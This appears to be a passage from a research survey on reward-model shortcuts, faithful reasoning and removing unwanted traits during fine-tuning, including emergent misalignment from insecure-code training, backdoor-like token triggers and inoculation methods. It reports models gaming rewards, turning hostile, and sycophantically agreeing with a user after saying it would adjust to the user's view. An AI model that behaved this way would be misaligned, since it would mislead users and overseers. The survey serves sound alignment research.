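These terms can't guarantee that the two parts separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, as their names suggest. If people preferred the longer answer in most training comparisons, length predicts preference. The adversary could use length, so training pushes it out of the irrelevant part, and the reconstruction term pushes it into the relevant one. In the two-feature example, quality and length predict preference equally well, so nothing in this loss could assign them to different parts.

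*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can, in theory, recover the intended features from data even when no one has measured the shortcuts. Any such proof must assume something about how the data arose, because in the two-feature example the data alone cannot show which feature is the intended one.

Even so, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue comparisons used for training, and to 30% of both in the test data. The last column of the table shows how many points accuracy fell compared with training on unaltered data. The other columns come from separate mathematics experiments, in which they also trained a policy with each reward model.

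| Reward model | Maths comparisons correct | Policy, familiar problems | Policy, new problems | Change from planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% | −1.7 |

InfoRM limits the information in the representation without splitting it, and it avoided most of the damage from the planted phrase. The limit therefore probably accounts for much of CausalRM's resistance too. It may help by penalizing the storage of an extra feature that mostly repeats information the representation already contains.

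InfoRM was less than two points worse than ordinary training at ranking maths answers, and it had resisted one planted shortcut, but neither result predicted its failure in reinforcement learning. The policy trained with InfoRM solved far fewer problems than before reinforcement learning, when it had scored 66.9% on familiar problems and 80.0% on new ones. During training, the predicted reward and the true accuracy diverged sharply.

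Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of a maths solution, whereas the other models scored longer solutions lower. They grouped existing solutions by length and did not edit them, so some of the difference may come from harder problems having longer solutions.

### Rewarding a judge for giving human reasons

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its reasons before giving a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared such reasons with those of human annotators. Their data consisted of comparisons that came with experts' written explanations.

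GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate, specific reasons and left out vague remarks. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons. The judge under test then listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human reason, then paired them to get the highest total score. Each reason could belong to only one pair, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could not count several times. *Rationale consistency* is this total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons.

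In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips". The advertisements had to stay within 100 characters and include the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B because response A used hashtags, exceeded the limit and never named the product. They also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, for a score of 75%. o3-mini scored 0%. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and it credited B with stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't check whether A's were too.

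The two models had similar accuracy over the whole benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 40% on rationale consistency. The highest possible score is below 100%, because a judge that gives five reasons cannot match all six or seven of the experts' reasons, and it may also give a valid reason that the experts did not mention.

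Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide a different goal, and nothing in these results suggests that.

They then used the human reasons in training. The reward for each judgement is

reward = verdict reward × reason reward

where the verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The reason reward is higher when more of the judge's reasons match human ones and when the matches come early in the list. For each match, it takes the share of reasons up to that point that match, adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and matches in positions 1, 3 and 4, it is

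(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60.

Matches in positions 3, 4 and 5 would give only 0.36. The judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong, however good its reasons, or if none of its reasons match. Training did not limit the number of reasons, and adding more to the end of the list never lowers the reward, so a judge could gain by listing many.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
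| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while adding the reason reward raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which had different annotators, training on verdicts alone lowered consistency from 23.9% to 16.8%, and adding the reason reward raised it only to 25.3%. The method therefore mainly prevented a decline on data unlike its training data.

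Verdict-only training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so verdict accuracy gave little sign that their reasons were diverging.

The researchers next trained a policy with each judge and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. On the creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% after training with the other judge. On the difficult prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap.

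### Does the verdict depend on the stated reasons?

These results show that training on human reasons made a better judge, but they don't show that its verdicts depend on the reasons it writes. A judge could learn which remarks experts tend to make and still choose the winner by length. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. On the chat questions in RM-Bench, which tests for preferences about style, the larger judge's score rose from 68.7% to 74.9%. This is some indirect evidence that the final judge relied less on shortcuts.

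Experiments on other judges show why written reasons are weak evidence of what drove a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers with a date or author and then swapped the labels. Judges favoured answers labelled as new or human-written, but their explanations mentioned only qualities such as clarity and completeness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also found that judges often rationalised when it changed the labels on summaries, though it reports no confidence intervals. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only text, so it can favour a plausible explanation over one that reflects how the answer was produced.

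Editing the answers would directly test what a judge's verdict depends on. Suppose a judge gives response B a 90% chance of being better, with the explanation that A never names the product. An editor adds the name, "Tips," to A's advertisements, changes nothing else, and runs the judge again. If the chance falls to 60%, the missing name probably mattered. The editor then restores A and adds emoji, which were not part of the explanation. If the chance falls to 55%, the verdict also depended on a shortcut.

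Researchers could test whether the reason reward changes what a judge relies on by running these edits on two judges, one trained only on verdicts and one trained on reasons as well. The second judge should respond more than the first to edits of what the experts mentioned and less to edits of style.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows what controls a test of stated reasons needs. Language models chose among short profiles and explained what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to that profile and asked the models to choose again. In the main run of 387 items, the models switched to the edited candidate only with the fact on 25 items and only with the irrelevant sentence on 7. With six candidates instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, and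 the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The strongest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. In the six-candidate run, 36 choices changed only when the irrelevant sentence was in the profile that the model had rejected by name, and 9 changed only when it was in another profile. Without this control, a test could mistake the effect of any edit for an effect of the missing fact. Rastogi also found that an early version of the program that read the models' answers had mistaken a candidate the model had just rejected for its choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked.

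In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that give only a score. They asked GPT-4o why a reward model had preferred one answer, then added the stated feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as expected for only 35–38% of the reasons. Yet a reader of those reasons could predict the reward model's preference 75–79% of the time, so a reason can help predict a preference without describing what drives the score.

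They then trained an explainer to prefer reasons that passed both tests, which raised the pass rate to 38–48%. The explainer helped identify six likely shortcuts from 50 comparisons. These included padding, polished language and repeating the user's details back. To counter the shortcuts, the researchers added them to rejected answers and fine-tuned three reward models on the edited data. They trained control models on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

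| Reward model | RewardHackBench, before | After ordinary data | After edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More training data of any kind accounted for over half of each gain. The edits added another 0.4 to 3.1 points on this test of resistance to reward hacking. On a test of general judging ability, one model improved and the other two became slightly worse.

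Editing the facts an explanation names and checking whether the decision changes is a better test of the explanation than asking a language model whether it is correct. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. They rated 84–89% of the explanations as correct, but the ratings barely predicted whether changing the named facts would reverse the decision (AUC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). When asked directly whether acting on the explanation would work, two judges scored 0.97 and 0.92 and the third scored 0.67, but identifying the reliable judges required making the actual edits.

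Training can also directly reward a model for depending on its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewards a correct decision about when to intervene, with a 30% bonus if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed that decision. However, the reasoning could still rely on a shortcut.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model built to depend on a person's stated reason for a preference. The method turns that reason into a direction in the model's internal representation, separates out the part of an agent's behaviour that lies along it, and uses that part to account for the preference. The conference abstract reports up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when the data change. The method assumes that the direction for a phrase such as "it avoided the obstacle" captures that feature and not something that usually accompanies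 it.

### Counterfactual errors in reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Training one requires examples of faulty reasoning where the location of the first error is known. People can mark the errors, but this is expensive. Automatic methods usually infer each step's quality from whether the final answer was right.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generated a chain of logical steps, verified it with a theorem prover, and changed one step to introduce a known type of error. Their program recomputed every later step as if the faulty one were true, and rejected the example if the changed conclusion still followed from the earlier steps. Structural errors, such as circular reasoning, had separate checks. A language model then turned the original and altered chains into ordinary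 prose with the same names and background.

In one example, the correct chain first establishes that a baker makes pastries shaped like animals, then concludes from this that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain skips the first step and draws the same conclusion. Both chains then reach the same correct final answer, so checking answers would not reveal the error. A model that judged the conclusion about joy without reading the earlier steps could not distinguish the chains either.

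The researchers trained process reward models on 20,000 of these examples and used them to pick the best of eight solutions to problems from seven reasoning benchmarks. They scored each solution by its weakest step.

| Method of choosing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Best model trained on other data | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Trained on counterfactual errors | 59.1% | 61.5% |
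| Most common of the eight answers | 57.4% (60.9% recalculated) | 54.0% |

For Llama, it is unclear whether the trained model beat simple voting, because the paper reports an average of 57.4% for voting but the seven scores it lists average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead. One of the listed scores may be a misprint. For Qwen, the trained model clearly beat voting but was only half a point ahead of the best alternative. On HANS, the test with misleading word overlap, training raised the score from 62.0% to 72.1% for Llama and from 71.0% to 78.0% for Qwen.

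Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical solutions, Llama's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The errors in the training examples were all of 11 types, and more than a third involved one logical operation, "exclusive or". A model could learn to recognise these types without learning to check whether a step follows from the earlier ones. Testing it on a type left out of training would help to show which it had learned.

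Finding the first error is also harder than judging individual steps. On 100 of the constructed solutions, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of solutions. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. A model can therefore judge most steps correctly and still often miss where the reasoning first went wrong.

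## Controlling which evidence language models learn to use

Even with a good reward model, a language model can learn to give the right answers from the wrong evidence. Developers try to control that evidence for different purposes. Some want the model to use what the prompt supplies, such as a photograph. Others want it to report which parts of the prompt changed its answer. Others, when fine-tuning, may want to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait that runs through otherwise useful training examples. A method for one purpose may do nothing for the others. For example, a model can accurately report that it copied a user's wrong guess and still keep copying such guesses.

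### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

A model that answers questions about photographs can often guess. Most cars have four wheels, so "four" is usually right whether or not the model used the picture. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward meant to separate the two cases. For each answer the model gives in training, the method does the following:

1. It takes a box around an object as the evidence region. The boxes come from COCO, a photograph collection in which people had already marked the objects, so nobody has to mark evidence for each question.
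2. It replaces the model's internal representation of that region with the average of its surroundings, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls.
3. It does the same with three control regions of equal size elsewhere in the image.

If s is the fall in log-probability, the evidence margin m and the reward are

m = tanh[(s(evidence) − mean s(controls)) / standard deviation of s(controls)]
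reward = correctness × g(m) + 0.1m, where g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m/0.2)].

The controls are needed because blanking any part of an image may disturb the model. Suppose blanking the three control regions lowers the log-probability by 0, 0.5 and 1.0, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If blanking the evidence region lowers it by 0.6, a correct answer (correctness 1) earns 0.90. If it lowers it by 0.4, the same answer earns 0.10. The reward therefore changes sharply near the control mean, and with only three controls, their random placement can determine whether the reward is high or low.

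In one example, two of the model's responses correctly answered that a car had "4" wheels. One assumed that there were two at the front and two at the back. The other identified one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare, and received seven times as much reward.

The researchers trained four models and tested them on nine benchmarks. Average gains ranged from 1.3 to 11.3 points. They also trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B with the same data and amount of compute, but rewarded it only for correctness. The table includes three of the benchmarks. FREAK contains images that contradict expectations, such as a rickshaw with three tyres, VLMsAreBlind tests simple visual perception, and MMMU contains college-level questions.

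| Reward used in training | Average of nine | FREAK | VLMsAreBlind | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.5 | 10.0 | 46.4 | 66.2 |
| Correctness only | 61.2 | 18.7 | 72.9 | 36.0 |
| Correctness and evidence, final answer | 73.8 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| Correctness and evidence, whole reasoning | 73.1 | 30.4 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

Training with the evidence reward scored 12.6 points higher on average than training on correctness alone, but about a third of that gap comes from MMMU, where correctness-only training sharply lowered the score. On VLMsAreBlind, correctness alone produced nearly all of the gain, though the paper lists the same starting score for an older model, so that score may be a copying error. On FREAK, the most direct test of whether a model uses the image instead of its expectations, the evidence reward added 4.4 points over correctness alone.

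The last row comes from a version that averaged the evidence margin over every word of the model's reasoning. It earned more reward in training than the version that scored only the final answer (0.259 compared with −0.009), but its benchmark average was slightly lower. The model could raise its average margin by dropping words that did not depend on the image. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to 3.6 tokens, such as "The beds", while the other version wrote 49.3. The difference in benchmark averages comes entirely from MMMU. The two versions were about level on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra reward did not improve accuracy but did little harm.

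The boxes determine which evidence the model is rewarded for using. When the researchers replaced them with boxes around random objects, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, which shows that the measure responds to the region's content. But even with the original boxes, the evidence region mattered more than the controls in only 64% of cases. If the boxes consistently marked the wrong object, training would presumably reward reliance on that object.

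The reward is also based on the assumption that the answer should come from the image. One test question asked for the mass of a cement truck (20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces) and came with a blank picture. The trained model replied that it could not tell from the image, and was marked wrong. The researchers consider this reply the intended behaviour, although general knowledge is good evidence for that question. Average accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points.

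### Why a changed answer is not always a better one

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve a model's use of medical evidence with two models, a proposer and a solver, of which only the proposer is trained. The proposer writes a note about how the case might have been different. For example, it might ask whether a patient's acidosis comes from a reversible metabolic problem rather than from shock. The solver then reads the note and answers the original question again.

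An early version rewarded the proposer whenever the solver changed its answer. But accuracy changes by

P(wrong answer becomes right) − P(right answer becomes wrong),

and that reward counted both terms as successes. The researchers give two examples of patients who survived. In the first, a note that raised diastolic blood pressure from 52 to 70 lowered the predicted probability of death from 64% to 15%, which corrected the answer. In the second, a note that raised it from 49 to 60 increased the probability from 3% to 59%, which made a correct answer wrong. These are illustrations and don't show how often each happens.

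Results from two later proposers show that such a reward can be badly misleading. Han and colleagues trained one on 400 examples and the other on 533, then tested both on 138 diagnosis questions. The solver on its own answered 48 of these correctly.

| Training examples | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Switches between wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 55.8% |
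| 533 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 60.9% |

A reward for any change would score the first proposer higher, with 49 changes against 37, although it is less accurate than the second. The researchers' revised reward is positive when the solver corrects an error or keeps a right answer, and negative when its final answer is wrong, regardless of any bonuses for a plausible note.

The solver's weights never change, so its large gain over the initial 34.8% doesn't show that it has learned to use evidence better. Some of the improvement may come from medical knowledge in the proposer's notes, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses when they prepared the proposer's training examples.

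### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to learn from it what the answer depended on, but it often omits what actually influenced the answer. The rationale consistency measure in the previous section compares a model's reasons with those of human experts. A different approach compares them with the model's behaviour when the evidence is removed.

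Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this comparison as a training signal:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and run the model with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the first model answers without the cue.
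3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The score is the geometric mean of the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Gains ranged from 31 to 48 points on four data sets covering language inference, ethics and law. On language inference, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

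Rewriting the reasoning reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. It also carried over better to cues that were absent from training (81% compared with about 67%).

The gain did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score on persuading cues rose from 34% to 72%, but the score on dissuading cues rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts suspect that the negation in these cues is the reason, since language models often handle negation poorly. They also trained separate models to make their answers to related questions more predictable, which produced gains of about 2 points. Neither kind of training transferred to the other task.

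The method does not try to stop the model from following bad cues, whereas consistency training tries to remove a cue's influence. In one example, a user describes eating their husband's last doughnut and says it was no big deal. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but said it agreed because the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective, and agreed anyway.

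### From the reasoning to the final answer

People who use a model may see only its answer, so Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train the model to end each response with a line naming the outside information it relied on, or "none". Their method, CREDIT, determines the correct line by removing the information, such as a user's suggestion, and sampling four new answers. The suggestion counts as influential if the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once in the four new answers. It counts as not influential if the model still gives that answer at least three times, or did not give it originally. The researchers discard the cases in between, replace only the final line of each remaining response with the correct one, and fine-tune the model on the results.

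Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on influential and non-influential information, so guessing scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models without CREDIT training scored 0.50 to 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them named influential suggestions only 1 to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

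Training the model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning did not have this effect. The trained model scored 0.74 on its reasoning and 0.50 on its final line. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an older method, verbalization fine-tuning, rather than Hase and Potts's method, but the result suggests that honest reasoning and an honest answer need separate training.

Part of CREDIT's score can be obtained without a model. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The rule is useless among cases where the answer matches the suggestion, because it names the suggestion in all of them. On those cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, which is better evidence that the model had learned to report what its answer depended on.

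The result also depends on which kinds of information the training covers. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B, which CREDIT trained on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

| Information | Before training | Trained on user suggestions only | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
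| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A model trained only on user suggestions learned to name either the user or no one as the influence on its answer. With the broader training, some ability carried over to new kinds of information, but the gain on metadata shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 when the researchers reworded the metadata. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and the influential one was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named that answer only 8 to 9% of the time.

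CREDIT, too, leaves the influence itself in place. With wrong suggestions in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly before training and 57% afterwards. The line "none" also means only that no suggestion changed the model's answer, even if one made the model much more confident in the answer it would have given anyway.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can teach a model whatever its examples have in common, including things nobody meant to teach. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

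In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain the broad misalignment that came from training on insecure code as shortcut learning. The training examples came from a prompt that asked for concealed flaws, as if from a malicious author. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" fitted every example equally well, so the model learned both. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

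Fine-tuning on harmless examples can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused it by training a model to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model associates such answers with bad intent.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT)*, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this by making the unwanted concept unavailable during fine-tuning. The developer finds a direction u (of length 1) in the model's internal activations that represents the concept, and removes it from each activation vector h:

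h ← h − (u·h)u

Fine-tuning then cannot use the concept to fit the examples. CAFT requires finding and labeling the direction first, so the developer must know what to look for.

### Inoculation prompts and adapters

To keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, Tan and colleagues ask for that trait in the training prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out afterwards, the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals.

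The likely reason is that training changes a model most where it gave the training examples low probability. In a simple model with one score for "Spanish", the usual loss pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of Spanish. If p is 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 95%, the push is 0.05, about twenty times weaker. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn them from training.

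The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in the production training that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied in 2025.

However, some prompts may still elicit the trait after training. Riché and colleagues found that models inoculated this way became misaligned again when told "You are *not* a malicious, evil assistant" or given other instructions that resembled the training prompt. The method is also limited because a prompt cannot elicit a trait that the model refuses to show or has not yet learned.

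An *inoculation adapter* replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights:

1. Train the adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

In one experiment, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no prompt could make the model use a cipher it did not know. With the adapter method, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

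Across nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than prompts did, but kept less of the wanted ones. It produced no new misalignment under the prompts that brought misalignment back in inoculated models. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted trait, but some of the hidden triggers returned. The confidence intervals for the averages are wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

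### GRASP: blocking the strongest direction

All of these methods require someone to name the trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find it from the fine-tuning itself. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records the change ΔW in each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition gives the strongest component of that change, with an output direction u and an input direction v. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again from the original model. At each step it removes that component from the gradient g:

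g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

For example, if u and v both pick out the first coordinate, uᵀgv is the top-left entry of g. A gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) becomes (0, 1) and (2, 3). If the weight in that position is 4 before fine-tuning, it stays at 4. The model can still use what it learned earlier along this direction, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. CAFT, by contrast, would remove the direction from the activations.

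Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest component matches the unwanted trait under three assumptions:

- The trait pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, with only the strength varying.
- The task is varied, so that its average push is spread over many directions (r of them) of similar strength.
- The trait surprises the original model, so its average push, α, is much stronger than the task's average push, μ.

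Apart from sampling noise, the match is then at least 1 − 2μ/(α√r), where 1 is a perfect match. If the trait's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing.

The researchers tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The first results column shows the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. The second shows how often the model wrote insecure code when given a coding task, which counts as success here because the training was meant to teach it.

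| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fourth row used GRASP's projection with a direction found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but returned in the second, presumably because the model came to represent the trait in another way. GRASP's own direction kept misalignment lower. Its result comes from 800 answers to eight questions, so a true misalignment rate of a few tenths of a percent is still possible, and it improves on the better version of CAFT mainly in task performance.

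On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to give subtly bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to other questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. With GRASP, the model followed the training style on medical questions as closely as the ordinary model did; both scored 2.28 out of 5. Removing the same direction from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85. Removing it only when the model was in use reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 questions.

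The third test used financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts that leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP raised it to 0.397, less than half the increase. The researchers also report that GRASP produced better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. But the original model scored 1.69, so it was better than either fine-tuned model on both measures.

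### Suppressing the wrong thing

An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait that the data teach. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt that only mentioned writing code did not help against emergent misalignment from insecure code. When they used data that made a model misaligned only if a special token appeared, the "malicious, evil" prompt that had worked elsewhere was much less effective. A prompt that attributed the behaviour to "an unusual token" worked, even though it did not name the token. A correct prompt can also suppress other traits. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use capitals less often, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

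Riché and colleagues tested the same kind of mistake with adapters. A random adapter had about the same effect as none. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait less than the correct adapter did, and also weakened the wanted trait. A drop in bad behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the developer chose the right trait. Comparing the adapter with one trained on an unrelated trait helps to check this.

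With CAFT, the developer may remove a concept that the task needs. A model learning to detect malicious code, for instance, may need its representation of malice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP to avoid this loss by leaving existing knowledge in place.

GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the strongest change is the unwanted one. If someone fine-tunes a model to answer in French, the change that all the examples share is probably the switch to French, and GRASP might block it. When the method's assumptions fail, its guarantee no longer holds, but the algorithm still blocks the strongest component, which every nonzero update has. This contradicts the claim by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues that the method "correctly does not identify" a factor in such cases.

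The compression method of Sun and Troitskii assumes the opposite, that shortcuts are in the smaller components. The difference may come from the data. Every example of insecure code had a malicious tone, whereas an ordinary shortcut, such as negation in language inference, appears in only some examples. A developer cannot tell from a component's size alone whether it is unwanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the strongest directions before blocking them, so a person still has to make that judgment.
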